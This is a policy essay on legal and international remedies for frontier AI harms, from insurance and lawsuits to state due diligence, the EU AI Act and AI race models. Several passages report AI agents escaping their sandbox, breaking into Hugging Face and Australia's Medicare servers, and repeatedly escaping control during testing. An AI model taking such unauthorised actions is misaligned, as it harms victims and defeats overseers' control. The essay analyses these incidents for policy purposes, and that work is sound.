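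Labs may also be unable to buy enough insurance. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it told investors that its insurance might not cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, the company said that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover one. Nonprofits suing Anthropic read an amended filing as saying that the entire insurance industry may not have it either. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholders, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes a reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no insurance policy can pay for human extinction.

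Partial insurance can leave a lab with too little financial reason to take a precaution. If the lab in the example bought $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets, its expected cost would rise from $5 billion to $6 billion, still well below the cost of the precaution. It would need $500 billion of cover for the precaution to break even. The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry could get. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but it does not limit the size of an accident.

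Another option is a minimum capital rule, which would require a lab to hold enough assets to pay for a disaster, much as banks must hold capital against losses. The lab in the example would need another $1.5 trillion to cover the full $2 trillion, in assets that a court could seize and that would keep their value after the disaster. Few companies, if any, could hold that much, and most could not hold even the $1 trillion at which the precaution pays for itself. The rule might make frontier AI safer by reducing the number of labs, but only the richest technology companies would remain, whether or not they were the most careful.

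Courts could also make labs pay more for near misses. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, when a lab caused modest harm but risked a catastrophe it could never have paid for. In the example, the lab can't pay $1.5 trillion of the loss, and 1% of that is $15 billion. If the same carelessness also had a 10% chance of causing a near miss, punitive damages of $150 billion for the near miss would add $15 billion to the lab's expected bill. The lab would then face the full $20 billion and would take the precaution.

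In theory, this is the most promising of the three remedies, because courts would collect the money while the lab still had it. But no American court is likely to award $150 billion for a break-in that cost the victim a few million. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Large penalties would also discourage labs from searching for their own near misses. Anthropic found its break-ins by reading its logs, and it might have been less thorough if each discovery could have cost it billions. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting much lower penalties for incidents that a lab reports promptly.

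### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, a US policy researcher, proposes protecting labs from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models if the labs volunteer to meet a higher standard of care (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). The government would authorise several private bodies to certify the labs. These bodies would compete, and the plan includes safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

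Unlike the Accord, this plan would have the government approve the people who check on labs. It would also cover the whole company, including its internal research. It would protect labs from lawsuits only over misuse by customers. People harmed by an accident could still sue, so OpenAI would have had no protection over the Hugging Face break-in.

But victims of misuse would lose the right to sue the lab. If a criminal used a certified lab's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue only the criminal, who would probably have spent the money or disappeared. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability shields of this kind also give labs less reason to do more than the certificate requires. Safety practices could then stop improving while researchers still know little about what works. A certificate that expired after a year, with a stricter standard for renewal, would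 partly address this.

Ball's plan also depends on labs fearing lawsuits, because otherwise they would gain little from the legal protection it offers. Stricter liability would therefore make the plan more attractive to labs, though Ball and supporters of stricter liability would probably disagree about how much liability labs should face.

### The lawsuits of 2026

The main suits over the dangers of frontier AI mostly ask courts to make labs stop or change something, with less emphasis on compensation.

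| Who sued, and whom | Where | Main argument | What they want | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI | State court, Highlands County | OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology | No new models without independent guardrails, no minors on ChatGPT | Asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September |
| LASST, a legal nonprofit, against OpenAI | State court, San Francisco | The Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law | An order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again | Complaint dated 29 September, which OpenAI calls meritless |
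| Four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | State court, San Francisco | Developing AI that labs cannot control is unfair competition | An injunction | Complaint dated 12 November |
| California against OpenAI | State court, San Francisco | Public nuisance and misleading the public | An injunction, repayment of profits and fines | Filed on 16 November, and OpenAI says it is being singled out |

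Florida's request for a temporary injunction (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026; Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026) would have the most immediate effect if it succeeded, because the injunction would apply before a trial. A county judge in Florida (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026) would have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail for a lab based in San Francisco. Judges can appoint experts and sometimes supervise complicated companies, but they have no standing team of examiners to check whether the lab complies.

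Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) has the most direct theory, which is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes the order LASST wants, which would be narrower than Florida's. But the computer crime law refers to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission, and OpenAI can say it didn't know where its agents were. LASST may also have to explain what it lost, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, not its own. Hugging Face would have a clearer claim, but its chief executive has praised OpenAI's cooperation, and a company that works with labs may have commercial reasons not to sue one.

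Lawyers from LASST also represent the plaintiffs in the broadest case, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the labs' leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such statements make it hard for a lab to deny it knew of the danger, but they don't show that any particular practice was unlawful. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is difficult when the main harm they fear hasn't happened yet.

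California's own suit avoids that problem, because the attorney general can act for the public without having lost anything. It also has more facts behind it. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesman replied that other major labs had faced similar challenges, according to *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026). That is true of Anthropic and Meta, but a common practice can still be careless, as the tugboat owner found.

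The fine could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each one. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each misled customer and there were a million of them. The injunction probably matters more, because it could require OpenAI to improve its monitoring whatever the size of the fine.

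### Courts alongside regulators

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they want both. A regulator can demand a precaution before anyone gets hurt, and this works even if the lab could never pay for the disaster. Courts can respond to dangers that no regulator foresaw, and a lab would find it harder to win over judges in 50 states than to win over a single agency. The two also reinforce each other, since breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence.

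The Hugging Face case shows how courts can fill gaps in AI law. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but the state could still sue under much older and more general laws. The suit came four months after the attack, though, and a final judgment in a tort case can take years or even decades. Most claims settle first, which pays the victim but sets no precedent for other labs. A lab could release several generations of models before an appeals court decides what reasonable care means for the first.

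Congress could speed this up by writing a clear duty of care into law, as the Senate negotiators have discussed. If the law let someone like the patient in California sue over a breach of that duty, it would settle much of the argument about what the lab owed her. But if it displaced state tort claims and left enforcement to the government, she would have to rely on officials to take up her case.

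## What can people and governments in other countries do?

The patient who sued in California lived in the same state as the lab. In the original version of the case, her hospital is in country B and the lab is in country A. She has no vote in A, and officials in B cannot order the lab to test its next model differently.

Australia was in B's position in September 2026. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare break-in in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. OpenAI had no legal duty to act in response. Foreign governments have stronger options in international law and in their control over who may sell to their citizens. Britain has also tried testing the models itself.

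### When a state answers for a private company

Under international law, a state usually isn't responsible for what private companies do. The main rules for attributing an act to a state are in the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. A company's act counts as the state's own if the company exercises governmental authority, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the act.

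None of these conditions fits the Medicare case. *Hostile acts without intent*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. Even if the US government bought part of OpenAI, as Trump has floated doing with leading AI companies, the agents' acts would not count as the government's own unless it used its ownership to direct them.

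A state can still break the law by failing to act. In 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, did not treat the initial attack as Iran's because the militants were not acting for Iran. It held Iran responsible anyway, because Iran had a duty to protect the embassy and did nothing. Once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation, the Court treated it as an act of the Iranian state.

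Iran's failure in the first days is the part relevant to AI because it was a failure of due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not harm other states. Australia's best argument would be that the United States took too little care over its labs.

Australia would have had a much easier case if a US agency had run the agent. The legal researcher Nuno Marques argues that a state which deploys AI in cyber operations is responsible for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, even if nobody intended it. OpenAI told reporters that its models had taken "actions we did not intend", which would be a poor defence for an intelligence agency. But because a private company ran the agent, the US government faces almost no legal responsibility.

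### The duty to take care

The United States helped to create this duty. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy, and Britain failed to stop it from leaving. The United States demanded compensation. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) contrasts how the two governments defined diligence. The United States defined it as care in proportion to the size of the danger and the power of the state, and Britain as "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The arbitrators leaned towards the American definition, and in 1872 they awarded the United States $15.5 million.

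They also criticised Britain for assuming that its duty went no further than its existing laws, and said it should have changed those laws if they were too weak. By the same reasoning, the US government today could not excuse a failure to supervise OpenAI by pointing out that Congress had passed no frontier AI law.

Canada had a similar experience with a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia. Sulphur fumes from the smelter damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State, and the two countries agreed by treaty to let a tribunal decide the dispute. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada paid compensation, and the tribunal also limited the smelter's emissions. The limits are more interesting for AI than the payment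 because an international body told a private plant in one country how to operate to protect people in another.

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors and officers died, by the International Court of Justice's count. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in the Corfu Channel case the Court found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and that Albania should have warned the ships. It based this partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts against other states' rights. IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) reproduces the passage.

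The International Law Commission tried to turn such cases into general rules on prevention. Under its 2001 articles, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. Several details suit frontier AI well:

- The risk can be a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of lesser harm.
- What counts is the danger a properly informed observer would have seen, so a government cannot excuse itself by having underestimated it.
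- A state has to keep looking for dangerous activities, including ones that became dangerous after they started.
- If two states have jurisdiction over an activity, each must comply, and they should act jointly where appropriate. Britain and the United States could not each leave Google DeepMind to the other.

The state does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong, and it does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. The articles are also not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them, according to a United Nations introduction to the subject. As of the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015), states had concluded no treaty based on them.

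The duty to prevent harm to the environment has a firmer basis. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that this duty binds every state, including those outside the climate treaties. A state breaches it by failing to take the measures within its power, not merely because harm occurs. The law firm Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains that companies' emissions are not attributable to the state, but the state may be responsible for failing to regulate them with due diligence.

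Courts assess a government's diligence objectively, in light of scientific and technological information, international standards and the risk of harm, according to a Columbia Law School blog post on the opinion, so a government cannot set its own standard of care. That would help Australia, because a court could compare US practice with the voluntary standards that labs have accepted since 2023. But the opinion is about the environment, so an Australian lawyer would have to persuade a court that the same duty covers computer systems. States disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is binding, and in 2015 UN government experts included a version of the Corfu Channel rule only among their voluntary norms.

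### What Australia would have to prove

Suppose that Australia brought a claim over Medicare and a court accepted that the duty applied. The two governments might argue as follows.

| Question | Australia's argument | The US reply |
|---|---|---|
| Could Washington have foreseen the danger? | A week before the breach, it restricted two Anthropic models over their hacking abilities | No AI agent was known to have broken into a foreign government's systems by itself |
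| Did it take reasonable care? | No federal law governed how labs ran agents internally | It had testing agreements with the labs and had just ordered a voluntary review |
| Did its failure cause the breach? | A rule requiring safeguards on internal agents would probably have prevented it | OpenAI might have broken the rule |
| Was the harm significant? | The agent retrieved non-public files and made a government server carry out its instructions | OpenAI found no sign that it had reached personal information |

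Australia has the stronger case on the first two arguments. The US order against Anthropic especially helps Australia, because it showed that the US government knew models could have dangerous hacking abilities and had the power to stop a lab within hours. The order's legality is doubtful, but that is a weak excuse if a state has to amend inadequate laws.

The claim would probably fail on the fourth question. Under the Commission's articles, harm must be more than detectable, though it need not be serious, and it must have a real detrimental effect on something such as health, industry or property. In an email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that Richard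 Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the incident "relatively minor", and a US lawyer would certainly quote him. The harm could turn out to be larger, because Hollingworth reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

The Commission also limited its prevention articles to harm from an activity's "physical consequences", to keep out disputes over things like monetary policy. It is unclear whether an AI agent's attack has the required physical link to the harm. The signals travelled through cables and changed a physical machine, but the drafters were thinking of activities more like running a chemical plant.

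Their own example suggests a possible way to separate the harms the articles cover from those they don't. They cover harm from a weapons stockpile that explodes by accident, but not harm from a war, because a stockpile does not by itself lead a government to start one. By analogy, the articles would cover loss of control better than misuse. An agent escaping from a lab resembles the accidental explosion, while a customer using a lab's model to make a virus resembles someone deciding to fire a weapon that another party supplied.

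Australia could rely on Corfu Channel instead, but it would have to show that the US government knew about the breach. No public evidence suggests that US officials heard about it before Australia did. If they had learned of it in August and stayed silent, Australia could have compared their silence to Albania's failure to warn ships about a minefield. The headnotes to the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) indicate that the Court accepted indirect evidence against Albania, partly because a victim can rarely gather proof inside another state's territory. Australia would need the same allowance, since OpenAI and the US government hold the relevant records.

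The larger obstacle is finding a court. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1985. Unless Australia found a treaty clause covering the dispute, the United States would have to agree to be sued. Canada agreed to arbitration over the smelter, and Albania signed a special agreement with Britain on the questions the Court would decide. Even a state that wins can wait a long time for payment, as Britain did until Albania settled its debt in the 1990s.

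Australia also has reasons not to sue over a test file. It depends on the United States for its defence, and the Lowy Institute expects the alliance to shape Australia's response.

A more realistic route is another advisory opinion. The General Assembly requested the climate opinion in 2023 after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with about 300,000 people, and no large emitter could veto the request. The Assembly could also ask whether states must exercise due diligence over frontier AI. The opinion would not be binding and would award no compensation, but lawyers could cite it in national courts and diplomats could cite it in negotiations. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the AI leaders' own warnings make international legal work urgent.

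Such an opinion might also help countries that no agent has yet harmed. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that the Court held that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole. According to Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*, an uninjured state can therefore demand that another state stop breaking the rules, but cannot claim compensation for itself. If the same held for AI, Kenya could object to careless training in California before it harmed any Kenyans. The comparison with climate fits a loss of control that threatens everyone better than it fits a break-in at one health agency.

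### Why a falling rocket would be different

States have accepted a much stricter rule for another dangerous technology. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, each state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and must authorise and continuously supervise the private ones. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object, or whose territory is used for the launch, is liable for any damage it causes on the ground, regardless of how careful anyone was.

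SpaceX now builds both rockets and frontier AI, but different liability rules apply when they cause damage abroad. In 2022 debris from one of its spacecraft landed on farmland in New South Wales, hurting nobody. If it had destroyed a farmhouse, Australia could have claimed compensation from the United States without proving that SpaceX or any US official had been negligent. If one of the company's AI agents destroyed the farm's records, Australia would have to prove that the US government had failed in its duty of care, and the farmer would have to deal with the company alone.

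The space liability rule gives a home government a strong reason to supervise launches, because it could have to pay for an accident. This is partly why the US government licenses them. It faces no similar liability for its AI labs.

The analogy has limits. Few private companies were active in space when states negotiated the treaty, so the rule placed little burden on governments. A piece of rocket is also fairly easy to trace. But if thousands of people have altered copies of a Chinese open-weight model, it may be impossible to tell which copy attacked a hospital, and making China pay for harm done by any of them would go well beyond making the United States pay for harm done by an agent on OpenAI's own servers. A strict rule for a lab's internal agents would be the closest equivalent to the launch rule.

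### Suing from abroad

The patient in country B could sue the lab in California without waiting for her government to act. Courts there clearly have power over a company based in the state. The lab would probably ask the judge to dismiss the case because a court in B would be more convenient, since the hospital, witnesses and medical records are all there. US judges have considerable freedom to grant such requests. In a 1981 case over a plane crash in Scotland, the Supreme Court decided that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's.

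Victims of the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, met this obstacle. They sued Union Carbide, the US parent of the company that ran the plant, in New York. The court sent the case to India, where it ended in a settlement of $470 million for a disaster that killed thousands. A frontier AI case would differ because the lab would have made its decisions about training and testing in California, and most of the evidence about them would be there too, which should make some judges more willing to keep the case.

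She could sue in B instead. Courts outside the United States sometimes claim jurisdiction over American technology companies, as a Kenyan court did in April 2025 when it ruled that it could hear a suit accusing Meta of promoting posts that fuelled violence in Ethiopia. If the patient won in B and the lab had no assets there, she would have to take her judgment to California. Courts there generally enforce foreign awards of compensation if the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant and followed a fair procedure. They do not enforce foreign fines under the same law, so a victim in Sydney may be able to collect compensation from a lab even if an Australian regulator could not collect a fine.

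Victims who sue under hacking laws face the same difficulty as LASST in California, wherever they sue. These laws assume a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj explains in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026), so Congress may need to act. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, expects Australian prosecutors to have the same problem. But Toby Walsh, an AI scientist in Sydney, thinks Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company".

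American lawyers are also unsure. InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic можуть опинитися під судом через атаки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of interviews by the news site TechCrunch, reports that one called the question uncharted territory and others said there was almost no case law. A foreign victim would therefore have to pay for an expensive test case in a country she may never have visited. A negligence claim would avoid the problem of intent, but she would still need evidence from inside the lab.

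The home government is even harder to sue. Foreigners injured abroad normally cannot claim compensation from the US government for carelessness, because the law that lets people sue it excludes claims "arising in a foreign country". In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that the exclusion applies even when the careless decision was made in the United States. If a US agency tested a model badly and approved it, a patient in B would have no case against the agency, and even an American patient would have a difficult one.

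The argument for home governments has a serious gap, because foreigners have almost no way to enforce those governments' responsibility to them in court and must depend on goodwill. Under the International Law Commission's prevention articles, a state should not discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury when it gives people access to its courts. Congress could adopt that principle for frontier AI without negotiating with other countries.

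### The European Union's market

A foreign government with a large market can pressure a lab directly. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models, give information to firms that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models.

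Labs have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above its 10^25 threshold. They must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. An accompanying code of practice gives labs five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Australia. However, the report would have gone to the AI Office, not to Australia.

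The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million, far more than the $1 million that California can demand for a violation of its frontier AI law.

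The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests. The questions covered safety and copyright, and a company that answers with half-truths risks a fine, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could matter a good deal, because an OpenAI employee who saw an agent on a forbidden message board could tell a government that isn't also a customer of the company.

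In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was high time for labs to get their house in order, and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed that the EU's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered about the summer's break-ins insufficient.

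That is a clear advance on what Australia could do. OpenAI chose what to tell Canberra, but it can be fined for misleading Brussels.

The legal basis is less secure than Regnier made it sound. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape a test. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which would exclude some of the agents that did the damage. The Commission can reply that a lab with a systemic-risk model must reduce risks from its "development" as well as its sale. The text supports both readings, and a court may have to choose between them. If the labs' narrower reading is right, the strongest foreign regulator has no power over the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened.

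Enforcement also has practical limits. Just before it began, the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, roughly one for each company that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They cannot examine every model closely. A recall in Europe also cannot stop a lab in California from training the next model, and an agent on a server there can attack a hospital in Lyon even if the lab sells nothing in France.

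The EU has also delayed some duties that would protect people when other companies use these models. An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images, but it did not delay the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. A lab therefore already has duties for the model behind a hospital's triage software, while the company selling the software has longer to show that it is safe for patients.

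### Countries with smaller markets

Few countries have the EU's buying power. Suppose a precaution costs a lab $300 million a year. If the EU requires it and the lab earns $4 billion a year there, the lab will comply. If a small country where the lab earns $10 million a year requires it, the lab will leave. More than 30 such countries would have to act together before the lab would earn more by complying than by leaving.

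A small country has a better chance of getting labs to accept duties that are easy to meet. If it required only a phone call within a day of any break-in, a lab would lose far more by leaving the market than by complying. Australia seems to be considering a similar rule. According to Information Age, national standards expected in 2027 may require AI companies to report when they mistakenly hack someone. But no country of Australia's size can expect to make a lab delay a training run this way.

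Smaller countries can also benefit from EU rules without doing anything. A lab that improves its safeguards for Europe may use them everywhere, because maintaining two versions of a model costs money. But it may instead keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. The Act's duties also focus on risks to the EU, so a danger confined to Swahili speakers in East Africa could easily get less attention.

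Data centres give some countries another kind of leverage. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states fulfil their duty of due diligence by regulating the companies that supply computing power. These companies can identify their customers, keep records, report dangerous activity and suspend access. A country that hosts a large data centre could require these measures even if it buys little AI. Mehreen Faruqi, a Green senator in Australia, wants to halt data centre construction there until the country regulates AI properly, because she thinks billion-dollar companies "will respond to strength".

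She may be right about the companies, but a moratorium would affect labs only if they needed Australian sites. They could build elsewhere, and Australia would lose the investment and some of its leverage. Rules for existing data centres would be more useful, though they could cover only the agents that run in them.

### Testers who cannot say no

Britain created the UK AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Labs give it access to some models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed so that its staff can measure what the models can do. In 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release.

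This helps the labs as well as the public. OpenAI reported in 2025 that British testers had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. The institute also publishes much of its work, so officials in Australia or Kenya can learn what a model can do without relying on the lab's own account. These publications are especially valuable now that the US testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

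But the institute is not a regulator, so it can neither require a lab to hand over a model nor block a release. Suppose its staff discover, three days before launch, that a new model can take over a hospital's network. They can tell the lab, warn British ministers and help hospitals prepare. If the lab launches anyway, British officials must find some other legal power to use against it.

The institute's access also depends on the home government's goodwill. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from British testers, Britain had no legal right to insist on access. A tester that relies on good relations can do excellent work for years and then lose access just when a more dangerous model arrives.

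The EU's AI Office has the right to evaluate models but only a small team to do it, while the British institute has the expertise but no such right. Parliament could require labs that sell in Britain to submit models for testing, and the government said in 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models. Britain would have the most power over Google DeepMind, because many of the people who build its models work in London. Its power over OpenAI would come from being able to close the British market, which is smaller than the EU's.

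### A say before the harm

The US government can restrict AI models used in other countries. In June 2026 one letter from Washington led Anthropic to switch off two models everywhere, including in Nairobi, and nobody in Kenya had any influence over how Washington used this power. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, therefore goes too far when it argues that no single state can effectively regulate a technology that a company can train in Silicon Valley and deploy in Nairobi within seconds. The article favours an intergovernmental organisation instead.

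The options available to people and governments in other countries reduce the harm from this arrangement but don't change who decides. A court might compensate the patient in B years after the accident, if she can find one that will hear her case. EU officials can question a lab and keep its models off the EU market. British testers can warn people, as long as the lab gives them access. None of them can immediately stop a Californian lab from running an unsafe agent. A person in the EU is still much better protected than one in Kenya, whose government has less to offer a lab or threaten it with.

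Home governments could close more of the gap by themselves. The prevention articles set a sensible minimum, under which the home government should tell other states about serious risks, consult them about precautions and warn them quickly in an emergency. Affected states have a right to take part but no veto. For frontier AI, the home government might invite Australian or Kenyan experts to observe a pre-release test and hear their objections before it decides.

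A veto for every country would be unworkable, because a lab could never satisfy nearly 200 governments, and some of them would object for commercial reasons. A right to be consulted would be much less burdensome, but the home government could consult other countries and then ignore them. The right would need to come with a further obligation, such as a duty on the home government to publish its reasons, which a foreign government could then challenge in the home country's courts.

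The US government probably wouldn't volunteer for this. American voters gain little from it, and the labs would worry about showing foreign officials their unreleased models. Other governments could offer something in return, such as sites for data centres, a promise to accept the results of US tests that their own experts had observed, or help in finding weaknesses before criminals do. Britain already offers help in finding weaknesses, but the White House still asked for British testers to wait.

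## Can a lab or a country be careful while its rivals race?

Precautions take time and money. If a lab delays a model's release by two months for extra testing, rivals that skip the tests can win its customers in the meantime. Governments similarly worry that precautions would let other countries get ahead. If careless competitors overtake a careful lab or country, making that lab or country responsible for AI risk does little good, because somebody else will build the most dangerous models.

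### When caution is the losing move

People often present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this argument before criticising it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least equals the most competent humans at every mental task. A and B can be two labs or two countries, and higher numbers are better.

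| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful. A promise from B to be careful wouldn't help, because A would still do better by racing.

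The table leaves out accidents. Suppose that anyone who races has a 50% chance of an accident that leaves it with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 2 instead of 4, and racing together is worth 1 to each side instead of 2. If B is careful, A does better by being careful too (3 against 2). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0). This is a coordination game, in which each side wants to do what the other does. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful.

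Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their figures is meaningful, and the same is true of these. But it matters a good deal which game labs and countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to force or pay both sides to be careful, while in a coordination game each side only needs good reason to believe that the other is being careful.

With the payoffs above, the accident risk changes the game only if it passes 25%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. At a 15% risk, racing alone would still be worth 3.4, so a government that accepted these payoffs would race. Even governments that try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about how high the risk is.

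Caution can be the better choice even against a racing rival, if an accident is worse than being left behind and the careful side escapes it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while careless ones bear the risk of disaster themselves. Assuming that only the careless developer is harmed fits an agent that wrecks its own lab's servers, but not a loss of control that harms everybody, because one side's caution would not protect it from the other's accident.

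Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because each side's conduct influences the other's. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. People playing a simplified AI race based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, and those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how company boards act with billions of dollars at stake, though the boards are, if anything, under more pressure.

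### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of the race comes from a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wanted to know how much safety competing teams would give up to be first. Their race works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
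3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI.
4. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1, so *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions.

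Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The leader then chooses

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, so it could expect a payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, it would. The result is a 40% chance of disaster, although neither team wants one. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%.

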